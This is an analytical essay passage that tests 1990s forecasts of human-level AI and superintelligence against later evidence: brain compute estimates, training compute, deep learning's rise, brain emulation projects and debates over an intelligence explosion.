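He found estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and put the chance that the task needs more than 10^21 at less than 10%. He gave less weight to estimates like Moravec's, partly because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain.

Both of Bostrom's figures fall within this range, but the agreement is not wholly independent, because the experts Carlsmith consulted included Sandberg, Hanson and Drexler, who had all taken part in the transhumanists' discussions in the 1990s. Carlsmith warned that the people willing to talk to him may have favoured low estimates, and that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

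### Running a mind and training one

All these estimates are for running a mind that already exists, but that mind must first be created. Present AI systems are created through training, in which the program works through a huge number of examples and adjusts itself after each batch. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition program that needs about 10^10 operations to classify one image but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

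The research company Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations in total to train Grok 4, a language model it released in 2025. A machine running at 10^17 operations per second, Bostrom's higher estimate of the human brain's computing power, would take nearly 160 years to do that much computing. The fastest computer of 1997 would take about ten million years.

Bostrom didn't count training computation separately because he expected a machine to learn as a child does, from adults and its surroundings. Running a brain-like machine at 10^15 operations per second for 20 years takes about 6 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/800 of the estimate for Grok 4. If researchers had started such a machine on Summit in June 2018, it would have completed eight of the 20 years by now. Finishing sooner would require a faster computer, and the first attempt would be unlikely to work.

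Moravec foresaw part of the problem. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would do the learning once and copy the results into every robot. Raising Bostrom's higher estimate by the same factor, which is ten doublings, would have moved Bostrom's dates from 2015–2024 to about 2025–2039.

In 2026 AI companies are buying so many chips and so much memory that supercomputer builders struggle to get them, the reverse of the hardware shortage that Moravec and Bostrom expected AI researchers to face. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), the two largest AI data centres together have the computing power of about 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the two sites could do about 2 × 10^21 per second. Running at 40% of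 that speed for 100 days, they would carry out about 7 × 10^27 operations, 14 times the estimate for Grok 4.

### Hardware as one premise among four

Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 operations per second and Summit passed 10^17 on the schedule Bostrom predicted. This is evidence that he understood computers, but it doesn't confirm either estimate of the brain's computing power. Neither machine could think like a person, and in the 2005 postscript that reported Blue Gene/L's speed, Bostrom wrote that general AI seemed to have had no dramatic breakthrough. This doesn't refute the estimates either, because even a computer fast enough to run a mind would need the right software, which nobody had written or trained.

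In 1998 a sceptic could reasonably say that no computer was anywhere near powerful enough for human-level AI. A sceptic who says so in 2026 must believe either that the brain's work needs more than about 10^21 operations per second, which Carlsmith thought unlikely, or that memory and communication between chips are the main obstacles.

Plentiful hardware could also make the later steps faster. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* raises the possibility that someone will discover the "secret sauce" of AI when the power to run a human mind is already cheap, a situation it calls an overhang. If each mind needed 10^17 operations per second, the two largest data centres could run about 20,000 at once, and if each needed 10^15, about two million. If the software came first, its inventors would have to wait for a computer that could run even one.

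In a comment on his post *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know*, on the forum LessWrong, one writer argued that this point had already come. He thought that about 1,000 graphics chips would be enough to train a brain-sized model and run a thousand copies of it, if researchers knew "the remaining secrets of the brain".

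## How the software was expected to be found

The second premise of Bostrom's 1998 paper was that researchers would find software to match the hardware. He proposed working out how a brain learns, then building a machine that learns the same way. He guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about the brain for this.

### A machine that learns like a child

Bostrom contrasted his plan with CYC, a project whose staff had spent more than a decade typing facts and rules of thumb into a giant knowledge base. He doubted that such "top-down" work would convince a sceptic. His "bottom-up" alternative would require programmers to write comparatively little. They would give an artificial neural network the brain's learning rules and something like a newborn's wiring, connect it to the world, and let adults teach it.

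Bostrom thought it would be easy to connect the machine to the world, since cameras, microphones and touch sensors already existed, and robot limbs and a speaker would let it act and talk. Ellen Jenkins, who commented on one of his later articles, found this astonishing. Bostrom replied in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* that people with severe sensory or motor deficits can still develop normal minds, on far less input than a computer can get from video. This is a good answer about the amount of input, but those people start with a human brain to make sense of it.

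The learning rules were harder to work out. Bostrom favoured Hebb's rule, which strengthens the connection between two neurons that are active together. It needs no teacher, but nobody had explained how it alone could store structured memories, so he expected that learning from reward, and perhaps something still undiscovered, would also be needed. He guessed that the brain might use as few as two or three rules, and that "we are not very far from knowing" them.

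Bostrom rejected *backpropagation*, the method most engineers were already using. In this method, a program compares a network's output with the right answer, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts every connection slightly. Bostrom objected that this worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rose dramatically with size. It also required feedback on how far each output was too high or too low, and he couldn't see where such detailed feedback would come from outside a few specialised tasks.

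### The evidence for a simple recipe

Bostrom was more worried about how a newborn's brain is wired. If evolution had designed a separate, intricate circuit for every mental ability, researchers would have to copy them all. He thought the evidence suggested that evolution had not done so.

Mriganka Sur and colleagues had rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway that normally carries sound, and the animals' auditory cortex became sensitive to visual features. Leonardo Cohen and colleagues had used magnetic pulses to disturb the visual cortex of people blind from an early age while they read Braille. The readers made mistakes, which suggests that they were using the area for touch. Bostrom added that other parts of the cortex can often compensate for even sizeable damage early in life, and that the cortex has much the same layers, cell types and circuits everywhere,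 even in different species. He concluded that the cortex starts out as a fairly general-purpose learning device and becomes specialised mostly through experience.

He admitted exceptions. People who lose the hippocampus, an older part of the brain, can't learn new facts, and no other area takes over. In 2023 the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer disputed the standard examples, arguing that the cortex in those examples builds on latent abilities instead of acquiring new ones.

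Whales and dolphins are another difficulty, because some have bigger cortices than people do but nothing like human language. Bostrom suggested that the difference could be as slight as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships, though he thought a few simple changes in structure more likely. He argued that human brains had outgrown those of other apes too quickly for evolution to have added much detailed design. If he was right, a brain can have plenty of the standard parts and still lack an ingredient that nobody has identified.

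In *One Half of an Argument*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) estimated that the human genome, the recipe for the brain, holds about 23 million bytes without its repetition, less than Microsoft Word. Describing the brain's connections would take about a million times as much. So the genome can't list the connections, and most of the detail has to come from growth, chance and experience. This is a strong argument against a separate design for every circuit. It's less useful as a measure of the work ahead, because the length of a program depends on the language it's written in, which also caused trouble for Legg and Hutter. The genome is written for a living cell, which already does a great deal that a programmer would have to spell out.

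Uniformity doesn't imply simplicity either. Phones of the same model are identical inside, but it is still hard to work out how to build one.

### Fifteen years

Bostrom's "wild guess" was that researchers would need "something like fifteen years" to understand the brain's basic principles well enough to use them in a computer. This would require much less than understanding the whole brain. In support, he pointed out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed in 1982 and that better instruments were coming, including electrodes that could record from many neurons at once.

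The evidence from ferrets and Braille readers doesn't support the fifteen-year estimate. It bears on how much there is to discover, and even a short answer can take a very long time to find, as Newton's one-line law of gravity did. The only support for fifteen years, rather than five or fifty, is that the previous fifteen had gone well and the tools were improving.

Earlier in the same paper, Bostrom wrote that the necessary knowledge of the cortex might be available by 2004 to 2008, "as we shall see in the next section", but the next section gives 2012. He also grew more confident without giving new evidence. The wild guess became "reasonable to suppose" at the end of that section and "not implausible" in the paper's conclusion.

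### Insect-level machines

Sceptics could point out that AI researchers had promised thinking machines before and had then made little progress for two decades. Bostrom's answer, which he took largely from Moravec, runs as follows:

1. AI researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had computers that did about a million operations per second, comparable to an insect's nervous system.
2. Human-like performance needs at least about 10^14.
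3. So no software could have made those computers think like people.
4. Sufficiently powerful computers are on their way.
5. So the old failure is no argument against future success.

AI researchers' machines did not become more powerful for decades, even though computers in general improved fast. In a passage that Bostrom quoted, Moravec attributed this to shrinking budgets. AI laboratories could use ten-million-dollar supercomputers in the mid-1960s, but by the late 1980s they were working on ten-thousand-dollar workstations, so falling budgets had cancelled out the falling price of computing power. After that, budgets had little further to fall, and by 1997 an ordinary personal computer did over 100 million instructions per second.

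The argument holds through step 3 if the brain estimates are roughly right. Suppose you think the software for intelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to find. If the hardware was far too weak, researchers would have failed either way, so their failure shouldn't change your estimate in either direction. But Bostrom went on to say that "the cause of AI's past failure" would soon be gone, as if there had been only one. Even with the hardware problem solved, we wouldn't know whether there was also a software problem.

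He also wrote that the machines of the 1970s had achieved "approximately insect-level intelligence", which would mean the software had kept up with the hardware. It's hard to see how anyone could tell, because programs of that period could do algebra, which no insect can, but even in the 1980s robots couldn't reliably cross a room.

Moravec had better evidence. Programs that read printed text became good in the late 1980s, when common computers reached 10 million instructions per second. These programs relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 million instructions per second, new programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Speech recognition improved in a similar way, and Moravec concluded that AI improved about as fast as its researchers got better machines.

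Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that these examples were a biased sample. He argued that many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because they thought those problems needed fast computers, and had instead chosen problems where they thought knowledge was the main limit. Moravec, he said, had offered no evidence about those problems. Hanson also asked whether, if computing power determines the rate of progress, it would make sense to fire most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

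In Moravec's model of this suggestion, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations get human-level hardware in year 20, while ten with supercomputers get it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error, since discoveries depend on luck and luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets". In saying so, he conceded much of Hanson's point, because the number of ideas people try would then be a separate limit on progress.

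Wlodzislaw Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, complained in the same peer commentary that speed was only one necessary condition. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only about a thousand times smaller than ours, and he thought AI's computers had fallen short by a factor of a hundred million. His point is fair, but Bostrom's whales have plenty of hardware and no human-like intelligence.

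Moravec rated a housefly, with about 100,000 neurons, at 100 million instructions per second, a speed personal computers had reached by 1997. If hardware had been the only obstacle, somebody should have been able to write software equivalent to a fly's mind soon afterwards, but researchers didn't have a complete wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain until 2024.

### "A lot of very fast insects"

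Alexander Chislenko made a similar point in the 1998 symposium that Hanson organised. He wrote that if we can model a small insect's intelligence now, and in forty years have a million times the memory and speed, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects". Anything better would need new design methods, which would have to be invented by slow humans or evolved by some automatic process.

In his replies, Vinge imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why superhuman AI had never arrived. They might cite "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the rule that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so a millionfold improvement in hardware brings only twice the gain of a thousandfold one. Vinge didn't claim the rule was true, but he suggested how to tell. If engineers went on designing every step of their programs, he would bet that the rule held. If they turned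 to unpredictable, "biological" methods for the largest systems, superintelligence was likely on its way, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms.

In *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) wrote that software was already failing to keep up with hardware, which he called the "Great Shame of computer science". Ten years earlier, his laptop had indexed his files in about an hour, but his new one, though far faster, needed all night. One reason is that the work in many tasks grows faster than the data. If it grows with the square of the number of files, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about 32 times as many files in the same time. Another reason is that software "breaks before it bends", so every addition to a big program risks conflicting with an older part. Lanier saw no evidence that people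 could write software clever enough to start improving itself, and he accused believers of hoping it would somehow write itself.

Kurzweil told Lanier to try doing a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He argued that programs were slow because users kept asking for more, and that programmers' productivity was doubling about every six years. But he also estimated that computing power per dollar doubled every year. Over thirty years, programmers would become 32 times as productive, while the same money would buy a billion times as much computing. Kurzweil seems not to have noticed that these figures would give Lanier good reason for pessimism if people had to write the software of intelligence by hand.

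Kurzweil's main reply was that engineers could copy the brain's methods instead of devising their own. He expected detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. He cited Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions that process sound and used the result to pick out one speaker against background noise. Bostrom gave much the same answer to Jerry Ravetz, a critic whose argument was like Lanier's. He said the objection worked at best against hand-written AI, because brains run well on unreliable and rather haphazard parts, and software modelled on them should tolerate errors too.

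Bostrom and Kurzweil were right that learning could get around the problem, though this did not happen by copying the brain. Lanier had conceded that speech recognition and translation were improving but treated them as exceptions, and both were tasks that programs could learn from examples.

### Backpropagation after all

In 2012, the year of Bostrom's guess, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in a contest to label photographs. The network had 650,000 neurons and 60 million adjustable connection strengths, and they trained it by backpropagation on 1.2 million labelled pictures, using two graphics cards made for video games. The right label was missing from its top five labels 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years most AI researchers had switched to large networks of this kind.

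Backpropagation turned out to scale, since the computation for one example grows roughly in proportion to the number of connections. Its poor record in the 1990s owed much to slow computers, too few examples, and error signals that faded as they passed back through many layers. Graphics chips, the internet and fairly simple changes to the networks solved most of these problems.

Training on text solved the feedback problem. When a network has to predict the next word of a document, the document contains the right answer, so any written text can be used for training without anyone labelling it. Companies begin training today's language models this way. A network that learns to predict words well also learns a great deal else, even though word prediction resembles the specialised tasks that Bostrom had set aside.

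| Part of the plan | What Bostrom expected | What AI companies mostly use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rules | Two or three, copied from the brain | Backpropagation |
| Starting structure | Something like a newborn's cortex | Layered networks that engineers arrived at by trial and error |
| Experience | Cameras, robot limbs and human teachers | Huge collections of text and images, then reward for good answers |

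He did get some things right. Simplified neurons are good enough, as he expected. Learning from reward is also used, and one general design now handles text, pictures and sound, rather as he thought the cortex did. Moravec's view also held up well. Backpropagation had been popular since 1986, so in this case researchers had the method long before they had machines that could show what it could do. Vinge's sign appeared roughly on time, since engineers have to test a large network after training it to find out what it has learned.

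Bostrom's guess of fifteen years pointed to 2012, where many histories of modern AI begin, but the match is mostly luck. He was guessing when people would understand the brain's principles well enough to build a human-level mind on suitable hardware. The Toronto network sorted photographs, and neuroscientists still don't agree on how the brain learns. He based his estimate on the pace of neuroscience, which had little to do with the breakthrough, so the matching date is no reason to trust his other dates.

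His more general claim has held up much better. He thought that a few learning rules, a fairly simple network and plenty of experience would achieve a great deal once the hardware existed, and the results since 2012 are good evidence for that. But he never gave this claim a separate date, so anyone who wants one now has to estimate it from the progress of trained networks.

### Brain emulation in 2026

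Other researchers tried to copy the brain directly. Bostrom reported that the Blue Brain team in Switzerland, which started in 2005, hoped to finish its 10,000-neuron replica within two or three years. In 2015 the team published a simulation of roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, containing about 31,000 neurons. It reproduced some patterns of activity seen in real tissue, but it didn't learn to do anything. The project closed at the end of 2024.

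Its director, Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that a human brain could be simulated within ten years. The European Union backed the idea with the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter of protest in 2014, many because they thought a full simulation was premature. The project turned increasingly to brain atlases and software tools for other scientists. It produced neither a working simulation of a human brain nor general AI.

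The largest adult brain with a complete published wiring map is a fruit fly's, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. A simple simulation based on the 2024 map correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts when it tastes sugar. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, which has about 500 times as many neurons. The most researchers have mapped is a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, published in 2025.

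Simulations can be much bigger than brain maps if their makers estimate the missing wiring. In late 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese colleagues announced a model of an entire mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons, running on the Fugaku supercomputer. IBM had already simulated over 500 billion very simple neurons in 2012, several times as many as a person has. Their wiring was loosely based on a monkey's brain, and the simulation showed no sign of intelligence.

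The uploading that some transhumanists hoped for themselves is still far beyond current methods. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and a wiring map doesn't directly record how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience. A copy would need both kinds of information to keep a person's memories and go on learning.

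## From human-level machines to superintelligence

Human-level AI would match ordinary people, but a superintelligence would have to be much smarter than the best of them. Bostrom's third premise was that superintelligence would "soon" follow human-level AI, though he never said how soon. If human-level AI arrived in 2045, superintelligence would have to follow within five years to arrive by 2050.

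### Good's explosion and Bostrom's short step

The idea that superintelligence would soon follow human-level machines goes back to Good, who argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design a still better one. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", a process in which machines design successively better machines at a growing pace.

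Good started with a machine that already far surpasses everyone, so his argument begins where Bostrom's third premise ends. Good's "unquestionably" is also too strong. Each machine might take longer to design its successor than its own designer took to design it, in which case the machines would keep improving without an intelligence explosion.

Bostrom thought human-level AIs would already help to build better AIs. He also gave three reasons to expect superintelligence soon after human-level AI, even if the feedback from AIs improving AIs turned out to be weak.

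One was faster hardware. Even if nobody improved the software, new processors would make the same AI think twice as fast after 18 months, and a few more doublings would produce weak superintelligence. At that rate, though, a tenfold speed-up takes five years and a thousandfold one takes 15. At the 23-month doubling time of recent supercomputers, a thousandfold speed-up takes 19 years, so human-level AI would have to exist by about 2031 to run a thousand times as fast by 2050.

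Another reason was that Bostrom expected the value of each improvement to "skyrocket" once AI reached human level, and funding to rise with it. But funding rose before AI reached that level. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, estimate that spending on computing hardware for AI has grown about 2.5 times a year for a decade. So part of the boost Bostrom expected has already happened, and that part can't also speed up the step from human-level AI to superintelligence.

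Bostrom's remaining reason, that an AI's skills can be copied, has held up best. Each human chemist has to learn chemistry from the beginning, but if an AI became a great chemist, its owners could copy its program or its connection strengths into other AIs, which would immediately be as good. Today's trained networks are files of numbers, and companies already run many copies of each. Bostrom was less sure that the best parts of several AIs could be combined into one, because that would depend on how they had been designed. If it worked, a single machine could equal the best specialist in every field, but it would have to become much better than those specialists to meet his definition of superintelligence.

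### Chalmers's argument

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument more carefully than anyone had before. It goes roughly like this:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, then soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI of that kind, then soon afterwards there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.
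4. So AI far beyond any person will exist before too long.

He added "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. He was also cautious about time, allowing "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon afterwards" to mean within decades. So someone could accept every line, see human-level AI arrive in 2030, and still not expect superintelligence by 2050.

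Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers called a method *extendible* if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't adjust the method to produce a superhuman child. Copying a brain has a similar problem, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original person, though it may run faster. Training a network looks more extendible, since bigger networks trained on more examples have generally done better so far. That is a good reason to expect some progress past the human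 level, even if the machines do none of the designing.

Chalmers based the third premise on what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% better than the last and can therefore make another 10% improvement, the forty-eighth generation after the first is nearly a hundred times as good. His evidence was that Alan Turing differed fairly little from an average person, but the difference in what they designed was huge, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

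Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, pointed out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is one example from the beginning of computing, before the easy discoveries had been made. It doesn't show whether the fortieth improvement would be as easy as the first. Thorstad also thought Chalmers had confused intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

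Chalmers partly answered the second complaint with a version of the argument that does not need a general scale of intelligence. It starts with an ability G for which any increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to make systems with more G. The obvious candidate is skill at designing AI. The argument then adds another ability H, such as scientific creativity, that tends to rise when G does. If people can make a machine with more G than they have, G will grow from one machine to the next, and H will grow with it.

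This version avoids the trouble with rankings, since it doesn't require deciding whether a squirrel is smarter than a parrot. But it needs separate evidence that each H rises with G, and skill at designing AI might raise mathematical ability a great deal and general wisdom hardly at all. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers practically every field, so the argument establishes superintelligence only if ability in nearly all of them rises with G. The Turing example doesn't help with this version either because, as Thorstad noted, it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

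### More and Hanson in 1998

Some of the best objections came from transhumanists, twelve years before Chalmers wrote. In the 1998 symposium on Vinge's ideas, Max More said he had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he doubted the next step, to superintelligence. He argued that people already have human-level intelligence and cognitive scientists have not used it to make anybody smarter, so he saw no reason why a machine with the same ability should do better. Even if the machine were faster, he thought people could match its speed by dividing the work among many researchers. He thought big improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

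More's objection is less convincing than it looks. People have failed to raise their own intelligence mainly because brains are hard to alter and there are no spare ones for testing new designs. They have been much better at improving machines. If researchers of ordinary human ability can build a human-level AI, they can presumably keep improving it, now with the AI's help. The objection does count against uploads, which would inherit the brain's tangled design.

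He also argued that institutions would slow a superintelligence down. It would need money, would have to wait for experiments, and would have to deal with companies, governments and people slower than itself. Businesses had used computers for decades before economists could see much effect on productivity. More therefore expected a surge in progress instead of a singularity. He may well be right that the world would not change suddenly, but a superintelligence could still exist in 2050, even if delays such as getting permission to build a laboratory held it back for years.

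Hanson objected that intelligence could get harder to improve as it increased. Some people pictured an intelligence explosion in which an engineer makes herself 1% smarter, then makes the next 1% improvement faster because she is smarter, and so on without limit. This assumes that each improvement is equally hard. But schools teach the most useful ideas first, and extra years of schooling eventually add less. Factory workers get faster with practice, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Computers had helped chip engineers for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because chips got harder to design as the engineers improved.

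In an invented example, a machine takes one year to make itself 10% smarter, and a machine twice as smart does the same work in half the time. The table gives the total number of years needed, which depends on how much harder each 10% step is than the one before.

| Each step is | 10 steps (2.6 times as smart) | 25 steps (11 times) | 50 steps (117 times) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No harder | 6.8 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
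| 10% harder | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 21% harder | 15.9 | 98 | 1,164 |

If the difficulty stays the same, the machine completes an infinite number of steps within 11 years. If each step is 10% harder than the last, the gain in intelligence cancels the added difficulty, and the machine improves at a steady 10% a year. If each step is 21% harder, the machine adds only a tenth of its original intelligence each year, so its yearly percentage gain keeps shrinking. The three cases are hard to tell apart early on, because the first two steps take 1.9, 2 and 2.1 years respectively.

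In 2014, Bostrom proposed that the rate at which intelligence changes equals *optimisation power*, meaning the amount and quality of design work, divided by *recalcitrance*, meaning how hard the next improvement is. He argued for an intelligence explosion largely by giving reasons why recalcitrance might stay low. For instance, after the first upload (a computer emulation of a human brain), programmers could simplify it and make it run faster. Thorstad accepted that these improvements would happen but saw no reason to think they would continue for long, and he noted that Bostrom himself expected diminishing returns from them.

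### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He calls it extraordinary and asks for extraordinary evidence. In one model from Bostrom's 2014 book, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares such curves with a 1960 forecast that extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026, though population growth slowed down instead.

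Defenders have mostly given up the most extreme growth predictions. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption, and that growth in finite systems usually flattens into an S-shape. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) distinguish strong and weak versions of the hypothesis and argue that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, likewise calls the most extreme scenarios "highly improbable" but describes it as credible that self-improvement could bring important changes within a short time.

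The transhumanists' forecast requires an even smaller increase in intelligence, because Bostrom defined superintelligence as a mind much smarter than the best people, without requiring it to be smarter by orders of magnitude. If human-level AI arrived in 2035, fifteen years of fairly ordinary progress might be enough, so the forecast could still come true even if Thorstad is right to doubt an intelligence explosion.

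Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and Moore's law continued only because companies kept adding people and money. Thorstad argues that artificial researchers would face the same difficulty because it lies in the problems themselves.

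Genewein and colleagues reply that artificial researchers are easy to add. Training 18 times as many human researchers takes years and costs a great deal. A company could run about 20 times as many copies of an artificial researcher within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They estimate that *effective compute*, computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, an eighteenfold increase takes about 15 months. They concede that this applies only to the thinking part of research, and that researchers of any kind still have to run experiments.

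It also assumes that 18 copies are worth 18 researchers. A reader of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's work doubted this, since human colleagues bring different training and ideas while copies bring the same ones. They replied by imagining copies of Ava, a talented researcher at a top laboratory. The copies could retrain and branch out, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to settle for less and less able people. The reader accepted this for a few copies, but thought a large company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory". Both sides have a point, and which matters more probably depends on the work, since many Avas would do well at testing known ideas but might all miss the same new one.

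*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work. Writing and printing had this effect because they let people build on earlier results without repeating them. Extra researchers can bring even a hard discovery forward, which matters for a forecast about dates, although Thorstad is right that they don't make the problem easier.

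Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is an application of Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, the whole can never go more than ten times as fast, so a single slow part, such as building a chip factory, can limit overall progress. This is a strong argument against infinite growth, but a weaker one against a short transition from human-level machines to superintelligence, since research at ten times the present pace would fit 20 years of progress into two.

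He also cites physical limits. Heat and cost have already slowed Moore's law, and the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Exponential growth in hardware must therefore end, but nobody has shown that it must end near the human level. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible on very little power. It would be a strange coincidence if nothing much better were possible with a million times as much.

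The last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each, exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

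But whether a gain is linear depends on the unit. Chess players use Elo ratings, in which every extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to a fixed opponent's by ten. A program that gains 400 points each decade improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in that ratio. Intelligence has no known natural unit, so "intelligence grows linearly" and "intelligence doubles" have no definite meaning until somebody picks one. This weakens Thorstad's objection and the models of explosive growth equally. A practical problem remains, because if each further gain in chess or weather prediction takes ten times the computing, somebody has to keep paying for it.

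### AI that speeds up AI research

Until recently, both sides had to argue from analogies with drugs, chips and Alan Turing. AI systems now do some of the work of building their successors, so economists can start to measure this feedback.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI would keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in human staff or computing power. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. It is close to what Good described, though they reserve the phrase "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. (Two of the nine authors, including the lead author, work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.)

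Their basic condition is

a + b × c > 1.

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. The elasticity *a* measures how existing algorithms affect the rate of further improvement, and it is below 1 when ideas get harder to find. *b* measures how AI capabilities affect that rate, and *c* measures how better algorithms affect capabilities. Multiplying *b* by *c* gives the strength of the loop in which better algorithms make better AI, which finds better algorithms.

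With invented values of 0.4 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.8 for c, the total is 0.8, and growth slows unless people add more staff or computers. If AI becomes more useful in research and b rises to 0.9, the total is 1.12 and growth speeds up by itself. Hanson's question about how hard the next improvement will be therefore amounts to asking whether the total exceeds 1. In the table of 10% steps, the totals are 2, 1 and 0.

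Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how close AI progress is to self-sustaining acceleration, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many AI tests. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, that makes research about 2.4 times as productive, short of the roughly fourfold increase needed. So acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

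The economists call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It depends on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and people can easily misjudge how much time a tool saves them. The economists also warn that AI might get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else. This is the same worry raised about Chalmers's G and H, which they are trying to quantify.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its own R&D Automation Index. In September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It has not found a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Both findings are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The findings are at least consistent with each other, because if 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as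 before, the whole would go only about 35% faster. Doubling the pace would require removing half the work.

Progress can also be fast without such feedback. Genewein and colleagues get their tenfold annual growth in effective compute by multiplying the yearly gains from cheaper hardware (1.5 times), more investment (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times), then rounding down. They call the result conservative but admit that each factor is uncertain. Three more years at that rate would increase effective compute a thousandfold. Someone with a human-level AI could then run a thousand times as many copies of it, or a much bigger system.

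They also list seven frictions that might slow or stop the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, and something that might offset each one.

| Friction | What could go wrong | What might offset it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Good material to train on runs out | Simulations, and data that AI systems generate |
| Resources | Money, chips or energy can't keep growing | Profits from AI, and greater efficiency |
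| Present methods | Large trained networks turn out not to be enough | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | Large numbers of artificial researchers |
| Abstraction | AI trained on human ideas can't form new ones | Learning from direct contact with the world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can reliably test superhuman work | AI systems that help to write and mark the tests |
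| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public anger lead to limits | Competition between companies and countries |

The abstraction friction is the most relevant to the definition, because Bostrom required scientific creativity. Genewein and colleagues ask what would happen if someone trained a present-day model on an equally large body of text containing only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity, since it would lack even the idea of universal gravitation. If they are right, a machine could master everything people know and still have to wait for experiments, as people do, before learning much that was new. Nobody has run this test at full scale, because there isn't enough old text.

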